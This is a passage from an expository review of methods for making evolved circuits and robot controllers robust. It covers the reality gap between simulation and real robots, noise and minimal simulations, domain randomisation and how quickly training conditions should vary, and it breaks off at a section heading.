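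Kim, Wong and Lipson tried to evolve circuits without any such single point of failure in *Automated Synthesis of Resilient and Tamper Evident Analog Circuits* (2010). They simulated partial short circuits and partial disconnections at a range of severities, and selected the circuits whose worst performance across that range was best, as Thompson and Layzell had done across chips. To save time, they used surrogate models, which estimate a circuit's score without simulating it in full. They then built some of the circuits, including low-pass filters, from real components and checked that these were also robust.

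The robust circuits had about as many components as ordinary evolved ones. This is a little surprising, since clocks, spare parts and voters all add components, and it suggests that some robustness comes from how the parts are connected. The same study also evolved circuits to be as sensitive as possible to any alteration, so that tampering could be detected. This required only a different way of scoring the circuits.

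Size alone is a poor guide to robustness. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments by Masner and colleagues on evolved sorting networks with a range of faults. As the networks grew, they became more robust at first and then less so, which means that larger networks don't survive faults simply because they contain more idle parts. Robustness fell faster with increasing size when the genotype described the network linearly than when it used a tree-like description.

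### The price of varied tests

Testing every candidate on five chips, one after another, would have lengthened Thompson's original run from two or three weeks to between ten and fifteen, not counting time for a chip to warm up or cool down between tests. Running the chips side by side avoids both delays, since each chip can stay at its own temperature for the whole experiment, but it requires more equipment. The slowest chip still limits the speed of the tests. In the 2000 experiment, some of the four chips received their settings through a slow serial connection, so the algorithm sent only the few settings that a mutation had changed.

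Simulation would have been too slow to replace tests on real chips. On a 233 MHz Pentium, PSpice ran the finished circuit more than 60,000 times slower than real time, so simulating a single tenth-of-a-second tone would take at least an hour and forty minutes. Modern computers are much faster, but an evolutionary run needs many thousands of tests. Slow simulation is also why mixtrinsic evolution, which tests circuits partly in simulation, suits circuits of a few transistors.

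The robust circuit was also slower to respond. The 1996 circuit responded within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a single pulse, while its robust successor needed a few cycles, which is a few milliseconds at 1 kHz. This delay hardly matters if a device only has to report which tone is playing, but it limits how fast a device can receive data sent as alternating tones.

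## Can varied simulations prepare evolved robots for the real world?

Thompson and Layzell's four-chip circuit ran tens of thousands of times more slowly in a simulator than on a chip, but with small wheeled robots, the real tests take too long. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which Floreano and Mondada evolved a real robot to drive around without hitting anything. Each of the 100 generations took 39 minutes, or 65 hours in total. Someone also has to keep the robot charged, repair it, and find a way to return it to its starting place before each trial. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007) report in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* that most researchers therefore evolve controllers in simulation and then move them to a real robot.

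### A simulator is a laboratory too

A simple simulator has regularities that no real room has. The same command always moves the robot exactly the same distance, sensors of the same type give identical readings, the wheels never slip and the battery never runs down. If these regularities hold in every test, selection does nothing to remove controllers that depend on them, just as it did nothing to remove dependence on the temperature of Thompson's laboratory. Thompson's circuit did work at 31 °C, but a controller that depends on a simulator's errors may not work anywhere in the real world.

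The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones (quoted in Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995, *Noise and The Reality Gap*). Early results were mixed. One group evolved controllers in a crude model of a Lego robot, and the real robot behaved quite differently. Another group's controllers transferred badly to a real robot but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on it, much as Thompson's population recovered when he moved it to a new region of the chip.

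Roboticists usually call this loss of performance the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, reserve that name for the difference between the simulator and the world, and define a separate performance gap:

performance gap = | average score in simulation − average score in reality |

No simulator can be perfect, so simulation and reality will always differ. The performance gap between them can still be close to zero if the controller tolerates the difference. Jakobi used a simpler test and counted a controller as having crossed the gap if the real robot performed its task.

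### No noise, realistic noise and too much noise

Jakobi and two colleagues at Sussex wanted to know whether adding random errors, or noise, to a simulator would help controllers evolved in it work on a real robot. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and built a simulator from the equations.

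They then evolved neural networks to control the robot in two tasks. In one, it had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to approach a desk lamp. For each task, they did five runs with no noise in the simulator, five with the noise level they had measured on the real robot, and five with twice that level, making 30 runs in all.

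The researchers loaded the evolved networks onto a real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of ten. One was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and the other for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated robot's. The average marks were:

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
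| Avoiding obstacles | Realistic | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Approaching the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Approaching the lamp | Realistic | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Approaching the lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise came out best throughout, but the evidence is fairly thin. The researchers gave the marks subjectively, and each row covers only five runs. Individual results also overlapped. One lamp-seeker evolved without noise got 8 for its match with reality, while two evolved with realistic noise got only 6.

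The most convincing evidence comes from two controllers whose failures Jakobi and colleagues could explain. One had evolved to avoid obstacles in a simulation without noise. There it always turned through exactly 90 degrees, which let it circle the arena forever. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route. Because its network ignored the sensors on one side, it then began to hit things.

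The other had evolved to approach the lamp under double noise. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, the light barely reached either sensor, and both readings were too low for the network to respond. In the noisy simulator, random errors regularly raised both readings at the same moment, so the robot moved forward. The real sensors had too little noise for this, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

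So the controller had come to depend on the noise, as Thompson's circuit had on stray physical effects. Each reading was unpredictable, but the amount of noise was the same in every trial, so the controller could rely on it. Earlier experiments by Grefenstette and colleagues had suggested that too much noise was better than too little, because noise encourages general solutions. Sofge and colleagues cite the Khepera results as a correction to that advice.

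The type of noise also matters. Simulators commonly gave each sensor its own independent error, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that the errors of some groups of real sensors tend to move together. Suppose eight sensors each have a typical error of 50 units. If the errors are independent, the average reading has a typical error of only about 18 (50 divided by the square root of 8). If all eight sensors share the same error, the average's typical error is still 50. A controller that relied on averaging would do well in the usual simulator and badly on the robot. Meeden added shared errors to the noise model, and controllers transferred better.

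### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Measuring a robot carefully and modelling everything about it worked for the Khepera, a simple machine. Mataric and Cliff argued that this approach would not scale to more complicated robots, because an accurate simulator would run too slowly to be worth using or take more time to build than it saved.

Jakobi's answer in 1997 was that most of a simulator doesn't have to be accurate. A controller is affected only by errors in the parts of the simulator that it uses. If an experimenter can prevent controllers from using the inaccurate parts, those parts can be as crude as the experimenter likes. Jakobi did this as follows:

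1. Choose the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model them roughly.
2. Find everything else in the simulator that a controller could use, and change it at random from one trial to the next. The changes should be so large that the only reliable strategy is to ignore these features.
3. Change the modelled interactions slightly from trial to trial too, by at least as much as the model is likely to be wrong.
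4. Score each controller on its average over several trials, so that controllers that do well every time come out on top.

The simulation has to change between trials. If noise is present in every trial, a controller can evolve to depend on it, as the jittering lamp-seeker did. If some of its trials had been quiet and others noisy, it would have failed the quiet ones and lost to a controller that could handle both.

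Jakobi's first test was a memory task in a T-shaped maze. The Khepera drives down a corridor and passes a lamp on its left or right. At the junction it has to turn towards the side where the lamp was.

His simulator modelled the maze as two straight corridors, with no T-junction joining them. Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze their readings are the same as in a long straight corridor, which is easy to model. When the simulated robot had gone far enough down the first corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of the second, facing the wall. The whole simulator took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

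This shortcut made the simulation wrong in one place. At a real junction, the robot has the opening of the first corridor behind it, but in the simulator it had a solid wall there. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them to their maximum in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest. A controller that used those readings to decide when to turn would have failed most of its trials.

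He also varied the width of the corridors (13 to 23 cm), the length of the first corridor (40 to 60 cm), the length of the lit section (2 to 12 cm) and the robot's starting direction. Following the third step, he changed the range of the sensors slightly in each trial and added a fixed error of up to 1 cm per second to the wheel speeds, so the robot curved when it should have gone straight.

Each controller had ten trials. Its score in a trial was the distance it travelled in centimetres, plus 100 if it turned the right way. Good controllers evolved within about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation. The same tests on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

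Jakobi loaded one of these controllers onto a real Khepera and ran it 60 times, 20 times in each of three corridor widths. It turned the right way and completed the course every time. A controller that failed one time in 20 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 60 runs (0.95<sup>60</sup>), so this one probably failed less often than that.

One of the three real corridors was 11 cm wide, slightly narrower than any in training, and the controller passed 20 tests in it. A narrow corridor may be an easy case, though, because it leaves the robot little room to go off course.

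### Better than evolution in the real room

Jakobi's other experiment allows a rough comparison with evolution on a real robot. The gantry at Sussex was a frame that carried a camera around a small black arena as if the camera were on wheels. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff had used it to evolve controllers that moved towards a white triangle and not a white square. They ran every test on the real machine, and the run took about 36 hours. The controllers were about 80 per cent reliable, but only in certain lighting. They failed if someone opened the blinds, and failed completely when the researchers hung up lamps that flashed at different rates.

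Jakobi evolved new controllers for the same task in a minimal simulation. On the camera's brightness scale of 0 to 15, a point on a black wall could have any value from 0 to 13, a point on a white shape could be 14 or 15, and a point on the floor or ceiling could have any value. Within these limits, the values flickered in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in others. He also varied the camera's aim and the robot's response to its motors, because the real gantry had a warped mirror and slack drive belts.

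Under the flashing lamps, one of these controllers guided the real robot to the triangle in 195 of 200 trials. In three of the five failures, the robot ran out of time, and in another, Jakobi was standing in the light.

So a crude simulation with varied conditions produced a better controller for the real room than evolution in that room had. The earlier controllers depended on the lighting, even though they evolved on real hardware, because the lighting hardly changed while they evolved.

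The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. Jakobi first tried the earlier team's type of neural network, but run after run failed to produce a reliable controller under so much variation. He switched to another type, which may be better at the task in any conditions. He also reports no runs in the same simulator with the variation switched off, so the experiments don't measure how much the variation contributed. Thompson and Layzell's four-chip experiment left a similar question open about their clock.

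Minimal simulation also depends on the experimenter's foresight. Jakobi called finding the features to randomise the hardest part, since many are accidental by-products of the way someone wrote the program. Thompson faced the same difficulty when he listed the conditions to vary across his chips. The method saves effort only if the behaviour needs just a few simple interactions. For a T-maze, the experimenter has to model a straight wall and a light. Simulating a robot that folds laundry would require a good model of how cloth bends, slides and sticks, and the experimenter can't randomise those details away because the task consists of handling them.

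### Learning which behaviours transfer

Another approach leaves the simulator unchanged and avoids the behaviours it gets wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, call this the transferability approach. Their algorithm tests a few candidates on the real robot and compares the results with the simulator's predictions. It uses these comparisons to learn a function that estimates, from a short description of any candidate, how well its simulation matches reality. Selection then favours candidates that score well in simulation and whose simulations are estimated to match reality well.

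For example, suppose a four-legged robot covers 100 cm with gait A and 80 cm with gait B in simulation. On the real robot, A slips and covers only 20 cm, while B covers 75 cm. Selection on the simulated score would keep A. After a few such trials, the algorithm might learn that gaits in which the feet hit the ground hard do much worse than predicted. If a new gait covers 90 cm in simulation but its feet hit the ground hard, the algorithm can reject it without testing it on the real robot.

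This method doesn't require anyone to list the simulator's faults in advance, because the real trials can reveal problems that no one thought of. Jakobi's method can randomise only the features that someone has identified. This method also needs far fewer real tests than the mixtrinsic evolution of circuits.

The method's main drawback is that the real trials use a particular robot on a particular floor. The estimates apply to those conditions, and nothing in the method favours gaits that would also work with worn feet or on carpet. It can also miss good behaviours. If a gait works well on the real robot but makes the simulated one fall over, it scores poorly on both simulated performance and the match between simulation and reality.

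### Domain randomisation

From about 2017, researchers training neural networks by reinforcement learning used a method very similar to Jakobi's, which they called domain randomisation. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes two types. Visual randomisation changes the lighting, textures and backgrounds in simulated images. Dynamics randomisation changes physical properties such as object masses, joint friction and contact forces.

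Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts a single network instead of selecting from a population, but varying the simulations discourages specialized networks in much the same way.

He and Xu (2026) trace the early results in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The following year, Peng and colleagues randomised mass, friction, damping and delays in simulation, and a real robot arm then pushed objects into place without further training.

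The best-known results came from OpenAI. In 2018, its researchers trained a robot hand with 24 movable joints to turn an object over in its fingers by randomly varying both the simulated images and the physics. In 2019, they extended this to a real Rubik's Cube. Their program started with little variation and automatically widened the ranges as the network improved. This reduces the risk of the problem Jakobi had with the gantry, where too much variation from the start left no differences in performance for selection to act on.

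Other groups changed how they combined the results. Thompson and Layzell had scored each circuit by its performance on the chip where it did worst. EPOpt, a method from 2017, trains to improve the average score across the worst cases, for example the lowest-scoring tenth of the simulated robots. One unlucky trial affects this average less than it affects the single lowest score.

### How far simulation now carries robots

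Simulators have become much faster since Jakobi's experiments. By 2022, Rudin and colleagues could simulate thousands of four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. Training a controller to walk took them less than four minutes for flat ground and about 20 for rough ground, and the controller worked on the real robot. In 2023, a drone trained mostly in simulation, with corrections from real flights, beat human world champions in races.

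In 2025, Ai and colleagues varied the robot itself, training walking controllers on about 1,000 simulated bodies of different designs. The more bodies they used, the better the controllers worked on new ones. The controllers also worked on two real robots that were not in the training set, one with four legs and one with two. This is like evolving a circuit on 1,000 different chips and then trying it on a new model of chip. According to He and Xu, nearly all the tests were simulated, and the real robots' motors took commands in the same form as the simulated ones.

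SplatSim, a system for training camera-guided robot arms published in 2025, replaces the simulator's artificial images with detailed three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes. Controllers trained in it succeeded in 86.25 per cent of real attempts with no further training, compared with 97.5 per cent for controllers trained on real data. The simulation-trained controllers therefore failed five and a half times as often. SplatSim's main advance is more accurate images, so its success rate doesn't show how much randomisation contributes.

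It is hard to say how closely another laboratory could reproduce any of these figures. He and Xu examined one claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks and between robots. Most of the papers compared their method with a suitable alternative, but only 15 also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication in their whole collection of 232 works.

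### What randomisation leaves out

A simulator can randomise only the quantities it contains. If it represents friction by a single number, varying that number will never make a simulated gear wear out. In 2018, Tan and colleagues found that randomising the physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking in the real world. They first had to improve their model of its motors, and then they randomised what was still uncertain. The following year, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the usual motor equations with a neural network trained on measurements of real motors. Their controllers worked on the real robot without further training, and it could get up after a fall.

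Aljalbout and colleagues list many effects that simulators leave out or simplify. Parts wear, heat changes how motors and sensors behave, and surfaces in contact deform and switch between sticking and slipping. A battery's voltage drops when the robot suddenly accelerates, so the motors are weakest just when the robot needs the most power. Randomising motor strength from trial to trial would prepare a controller for a battery that is weak throughout, but not necessarily for one that weakens in the middle of a jump.

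Soft objects are the clearest case where simulation still falls short. In 2018, Matas and colleagues trained a robot arm to handle cloth in a simulator that randomised its images and physics. The real arm succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at the easiest task, but only about 40 per cent at folding a cloth diagonally and 47 per cent at hanging one up. Researchers He and Xu compare this with later work on cloth, in which teams transferred something other than a complete controller, such as a single flinging movement that they then adjusted on the real robot. They conclude that adding more randomisation has narrowed the gap between simulation and reality least, though they warn that the experiments are too different to rank.

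Randomisation can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot has to be able to stop within half a metre. Its highest safe speed is the square root of 2 × *μ* × *g* × *d*, where *μ* is the friction between its wheels and the floor, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *d* is the stopping distance. That is 2.8 metres per second on a dry floor with a *μ* of 0.8, and 1.4 on a wet floor with a *μ* of 0.2. If the training floors range from wet to dry and the robot can't tell them apart, it has to drive at 1.4 metres per second everywhere to avoid collisions. In a building whose floors are always dry, it would drive at half its highest safe speed.

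*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) also reports that controllers from randomised training tend to do worse where they are used than controllers adapted to that place. He and Xu consider the caution of randomised training worthwhile when the conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, and wasteful otherwise.

An engineer could make a delivery robot faster by leaving wet floors out of its training, but a spilled drink might then cause a collision. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) considered variation necessary for evolved controllers to cross the reality gap, but wrote that the field did not yet have methods for choosing suitable ranges of variation. He and Xu (2026) found that roboticists still chose these ranges largely by experiment.

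## How much should training conditions vary, and how quickly?

Besides the range of conditions, experimenters have to choose how many to test each candidate in and how often to replace them. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi, 2017) is the most detailed study of these two choices. Its best results came from testing each candidate in 25 conditions and replacing all 25 every 100 generations. Later work shows that the best replacement rate depends on the algorithm.

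### Balancing two poles on a slope

The task was to balance two hinged poles, one ten times as long as the other, on a simulated cart by pushing the cart back and forth along a track. The track could slope by up to 15 degrees, and its friction varied, as did the starting positions and speeds of the cart and poles. The controller was a small neural network that could sense the slope and friction, so it could learn to behave differently in different conditions.

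A trial lasted up to 1,000 time steps, or ten simulated seconds. It ended early if a pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart ran off the track. A candidate's score was the fraction of the 1,000 steps it lasted, averaged over its trials.

Milano and colleagues evolved controllers under three regimes: conditions that stayed fixed throughout evolution, conditions redrawn at random every generation, and conditions redrawn at random every 100 generations. They tested the evolved controllers in 1,000 random conditions from the same ranges, so the study measures interpolation, not extrapolation.

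Each run could use up to 50 million trials. The researchers tried various mutation rates and amounts of random noise in the selection, and the table gives the best average score, out of 1,000, in each regime.

| Trials per candidate | Conditions never change | New conditions every generation | New conditions every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 130 | not reported |
| 25 | not reported | 710 | 760 |
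| 50 | 646 | 699 | 745 |
| 200 | 659 | 617 | 679 |

The number of conditions each candidate was tested in mattered most. When the conditions changed every generation, going from one trial to 25 raised the score from 130 to 710, while changing them more slowly added only 50 points. When the conditions never changed, more trials could partly make up for it, but 300 trials scored lower than 200, and neither matched the best score achieved with changing conditions.

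Changing the conditions every 10, 25, 50, 100 or 200 generations gave statistically indistinguishable results. All five intervals worked better than changing them every generation or every 500 or more generations.

Occasional change had the incidental advantage of needing fewer tests than change every generation, because the algorithm re-tested surviving parents only when the conditions changed. But this can't be the whole explanation for its better results, because it also did better when every regime ran for 5,000 generations.

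### Were some environments lucky?

A population that meets many sets of conditions might eventually meet an especially helpful one, such as an easy set in which it acquires a useful skill. To test this, Milano and colleagues took populations from the occasional-change regime after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 generations. They made 100 copies of each and evolved each copy in a different environment for another 500 generations. Every 100 generations, they tested the copies on 729 conditions, covering all combinations of six variables at three values each.

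The populations from generations 1,000 and 5,000 improved by similar amounts in all 100 environments. By generation 10,000 the changes were about a tenth as large, and a few environments made the populations slightly worse. No environment stood out as unusually helpful, but the published figures are averages over ten runs, so an environment that helped only one population could go unnoticed.

The researchers' explanation is that new conditions push a population to change, and that it then needs a stable period to build on the changes. They tested controllers and their ancestors from 100 generations earlier under the same 729 conditions, and counted the conditions in which one succeeded and the other failed. This count was highest when conditions changed occasionally, and its correlation with final performance was 0.52 (1 would be perfect). But a population that improves faster will also succeed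 in more conditions where its ancestors failed, so the correlation doesn't show that faster change in the controllers caused the better performance.

### Tracking one condition and forgetting the other

An example shows why very slow change can be harmful. Suppose a device has to work in both heat and cold. A hot specialist scores 1.00 in heat and 0.20 in cold, a cold specialist scores the reverse, and a generalist scores 0.80 in both. If every candidate is tested in both, each specialist averages 0.60 and the generalist wins.

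Now suppose that each generation is tested in only one condition, and that candidates have offspring in proportion to their scores. The ratio of hot specialists to generalists is multiplied by 1.25 (1.00 / 0.80) in each hot generation and by 0.25 (0.20 / 0.80) in each cold one. If heat and cold alternate every generation, the ratio falls to 31 per cent of its previous value (1.25 × 0.25) every two generations. A population that began with 50 of each will probably have lost its hot specialists after ten generations.

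If the heat instead lasts 30 generations, the ratio of hot specialists to generalists grows by a factor of about 800 (1.25<sup>30</sup>). A population of 100 would then contain about 0.1 generalists on average, so it has probably lost them all. When the cold arrives, the population has to adapt again from hot specialists, and cold specialists may well appear before generalists do. If they do, the population adapts to each condition in turn and loses its adaptation to the previous one.

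This example assumes that the population already contains generalists. Evolving them also takes time, so conditions can change too fast as well as too slowly. *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists* (2019) analyses this with simulated populations. Each condition has to last long enough for specialists to evolve into generalists, but not so long that generalists turn back into specialists. A constant speed that meets both requirements exists only if the population starts close enough to a generalist and generalists are common enough among the possible designs. When no such speed existed, a "chirp", in which the conditions switch faster and faster, still produced generalists in the simulations.

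In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) observed tracking and forgetting in neural networks. In most of their experiments, the task changed every 200 generations. On two control problems, they repeatedly reversed the effect of the controls. A genetic algorithm learned each version fully, but just after each switch it did no better than an untrained network. The other evolutionary method they tested, an evolution strategy, got stuck on the first version it solved. They tested a network with the population's average weights, so some individual members may have remembered more.

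Elsewhere, the evolution strategy forgot less than the genetic algorithm in every setting, and in eight of 18 it had the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones. The strategy keeps one central network and moves it towards whichever randomly altered copies score well, which favours networks that still work when their weights change a little. Nisioti and colleagues found that the method was more likely to learn a new task without losing the old one if many slightly altered copies of a network could do both. But the tasks and the algorithms differed in many other ways, so this is a correlation too.

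### The best speed depends on the algorithm

The 2017 study used a single simple algorithm. *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2018) compared five algorithms on a version of the pole task with a flat track and a longer second pole, which is harder to balance. The study tested each candidate in 20 starting positions, and the finished controllers in 500 others. The scores below are out of 1, averaged over 40 runs. The middle column gives the best result from changing the conditions every 10, 25, 50 or 100 generations.

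| Algorithm | Never | Every 10 to 100 generations | Every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple evolution strategy (SSS) | 0.043 | 0.335 | 0.151 |
| CMA-ES | 0.364 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
| xNES | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.567 |
| sNES | 0.325 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| NEAT | 0.174 | 0.194 | 0.166 |

Four of the five algorithms did better with some change than with none. The exception was NEAT, which evolves the network's structure as well as its weights and did poorly at every speed of change. Moderate change was best for CMA-ES and for the simple strategy, which resembles the 2017 algorithm. sNES did best when the conditions changed every generation, and xNES did about equally well at most speeds.

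The simple strategy keeps a population of individual candidates, whereas CMA-ES, xNES and sNES keep a probability distribution, draw new candidates from it each generation, and gradually shift it towards the better ones. Pagliuca and Nolfi suggest that this gradual shift averages over the conditions of many generations, which would explain why xNES and sNES perform well when conditions change quickly. However, CMA-ES works in much the same way and did best when conditions changed at a moderate speed, so this explanation is incomplete. An engineer with a new algorithm would have to try several speeds of change.

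Thompson kept his five chips at fixed extremes of temperature and voltage, so his experiment corresponds to the pole regime in which conditions never changed. The pole results suggest that occasionally changing the temperatures and voltages might have produced more robust circuits. Changing them only every 100 generations would also mean less waiting for the chips to warm up or cool down than changing them more often.

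### Why varying the examples failed for multiplication

The clearest case in which variation did not help is Miller and Thomson's three-bit multiplier, which never generalised even when each generation was evaluated on a new random part of the 64-row truth table. Gordon and Bentley conclude that evolution had "little memory" in this problem.

When the tests always use the same part of the table, they contain too little information to determine the rest. Each product has six bits, so if 16 rows are missing, 96 bits are untested, and 2<sup>96</sup> different tables fit every test. A person who noticed the pattern would choose multiplication because it is a simple rule, but the algorithm did not favor simple rules.

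Similar cases also help little for a multiplier circuit. A controller that can balance a pole starting at a tilt of 2 or 4 degrees will probably manage 3. But 5 × 3 is 001111 in binary and 5 × 4 is 010100, which differ in four of the six bits, so a circuit that gets one product right may get the next one wrong.

New random samples should work better in principle, because over many generations they cover the whole table. But they are an unreliable way to rank nearly correct circuits. Suppose one circuit is wrong on three rows and another on two different rows, and each generation tests a random 32 of the 64. The worse circuit then scores higher in about 19 per cent of generations and ties in another 31 per cent. A mutation that corrects one row and breaks two others can also look like an improvement when the two broken rows are missing from the sample. In other work, Miller's group evolved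 correct three-bit multipliers, so evolution can produce them.

However, the contrast with the pole task is partly due to different standards for success. A multiplier counts as general only if it is right on all 64 rows, while the best pole-balancing controllers averaged 760 out of 1,000 and were not considered failures.

### Lucky scores

Varied conditions also make scores noisy, because some candidates get easier tests than others. Suppose 100 candidates would all average 0.70 over every possible condition, and each is tested in a different set of 20. If a candidate's results vary across conditions with a standard deviation of 0.4, its average over 20 conditions will have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The luckiest of the 100 will score about 0.92. A better candidate, with a true average of 0.75, will typically score below more than a quarter of them.

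The simplest remedy is to test every candidate in a generation under the same conditions, as both pole-balancing studies did. An easy set of conditions then raises every candidate's score. The shared set can still favour candidates that happen to suit it, which is one reason to change it later.

*Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes a version that takes less computation, for an algorithm that creates candidates in pairs, one by adding a random change to the network's weights and the other by subtracting the same change. Normally each candidate gets its own random conditions. Giving both members of a pair the same conditions makes the comparison fairer and reduces the algorithm's difficulty with varied environments.

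Lucky scores can also persist, because many algorithms carry their best candidates over unchanged and may keep the old scores to save time. In the example above, the candidate that scored 0.92 by luck would keep that score, and a new candidate with a true average of 0.85 would have only about a 22 per cent chance of beating it. Pagliuca and Nolfi therefore recommend re-testing the candidates that are carried over. This adds many tests, and in most of the environments that Nisioti and colleagues used, half of the genetic algorithm's tests were of candidates it already had.

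Luck also affects the choice of the final design. The candidate with the highest score in a run was usually tested in favourable conditions. Pagliuca and Nolfi instead retested the best candidate of each generation in new conditions and kept the one that did best there. This candidate often came from the middle of a run, and sometimes from near the beginning, so testing only the last generation would often have missed it.

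### More conditions or more generations?

When the total number of trials is fixed, testing each candidate under more conditions leaves fewer generations. If survivors are not re-tested, a population of 100 can evolve for 20,000 generations on 50 million trials when each candidate gets 25 trials, but for only 2,500 generations when each gets 200.

Pagliuca and Nolfi varied the number of conditions per candidate from 1 to 1,000, with new conditions every generation. The score of xNES rose from 0.087 with one condition to 0.508 with ten and 0.605 with 50, stayed level up to 200, and fell to 0.517 with 1,000. The score with one condition may be too low, because the separate test of each generation's best candidate used 500 trials from the same budget. Runs with one condition per candidate may have spent most of their trials on that test.

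A few conditions can be enough if the task is forgiving. In a car-racing simulator, Pagliuca and Nolfi tested each candidate from only three starting points, which they changed every 20 generations. The best controllers from four of the five algorithms beat the best human-designed program on that track. The top controller scored 5,078 and the human-designed program 4,659, on a scale based on distance covered. But all the tests used the same track and car, so the results show only that these controllers could start from anywhere on a familiar circuit.

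### Easy conditions first, or hard ones?

Choosing conditions at random may waste tests on those that every candidate can already handle, or that none can. A common alternative is to start with a narrow or easy range and widen it, as OpenAI did automatically with its robot hand. In older experiments, researchers did this manually, for example by having robots track large stationary targets first, then small ones, then moving ones. However, someone has to decide in advance what counts as harder, and a task may be difficult in several unrelated ways.

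*Automated Curriculum Learning for Embodied Agents* (Milano and Nolfi, 2021) describes an algorithm that chooses training conditions by estimating how hard each one is from how well recent candidates did in it. The method was tested on a pole-balancing task with 15,625 possible starting states and on a two-legged walker that had to cross a course of stumps, stairs and holes. After an initial period of random tests, every candidate got a mixture of conditions from the easiest to the hardest. This beat random choice on both tasks, although the conditions were no harder on average, so much of the benefit probably came from comparing candidates more fairly, on similarly difficult sets of conditions. Choosing hard conditions more often improved the results further. The method keeps a difficulty estimate for every combination of conditions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with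 the number of things that vary.

In *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization*, Barba, Yaman and Iacca (2024) gave simulated walkers a different body each generation. For a two-legged walker, going through 36 bodies in order of size worked better within the training range than choosing the same bodies at random (median scores of 249 and 217). The order made no significant difference outside that range, or for a second walker.

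Barba and colleagues also tried choosing bodies mostly from the edges of the training range. For the two-legged walker, this gave significantly better results on bodies outside the range than any other way of choosing them at random, though the median score there was still only 36. It lowered the median score inside the range to 219, from 254 when all sizes were equally likely.

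## Can evolution prepare a system for conditions beyond any it has met?

Barba and colleagues' simulated walkers did far worse on bodies outside their training range, however the researchers chose the training bodies. Selection can't reward a design for its performance in conditions no candidate has met. But research that began with simulated logic circuits suggests that a population's history can leave it better prepared for some new conditions than others.

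A prepared system may work in a new condition at once, with its design unchanged, or it may fail at first but adapt in fewer generations of further evolution than an unprepared system would need. A manufacturer of sealed devices, which can't keep evolving, needs the first kind of preparation. The best-known results are of the second kind.

### Goals made of the same parts

Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel evolved simulated circuits whose task kept changing. Kashtan and Alon described the method in 2005, and Kashtan, Noor and Alon measured its effect on the speed of evolution in 2007. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarizes both studies.

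The circuits had four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both of their inputs are 1. The population alternated between two goals, changing every 20 generations:

G1 = (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*)

G2 = (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Both goals contain the same two XOR problems and differ only in how they combine the answers. The group calls this arrangement modularly varying goals.

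When the goal was always G1, evolution typically produced a 10-gate circuit that nobody could divide into parts with separate functions. With alternating goals, it typically produced an 11-gate circuit made of three modules, or nearly independent groups of gates. Two modules computed the XORs, and the third combined their results. When the goal changed, mutations rewired the third module and left the other two unchanged.

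G1 and G2 require different answers for eight of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for G1 scores 0.50 just after the switch to G2. A circuit with its output stuck at 1 would score 0.75. The modular circuit therefore does not work under the other goal until it has mutated. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) notes this limit and proposes a different route to modules, in which one genotype must produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions. That is closer to what a sealed device needs, but selection acts on each pattern, so none of the conditions is new.

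Alternating goals also made evolution faster. The group compared the median number of generations that random populations needed to reach a perfect solution with and without changes of goal. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a constant goal. A goal that takes ten times as long as another to reach under constant conditions has about five times the speed-up, so it takes only about twice as long when goals alternate. Switching between unrelated, randomly chosen goals rarely helped and usually disrupted the search.

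### Why two goals can be easier than one

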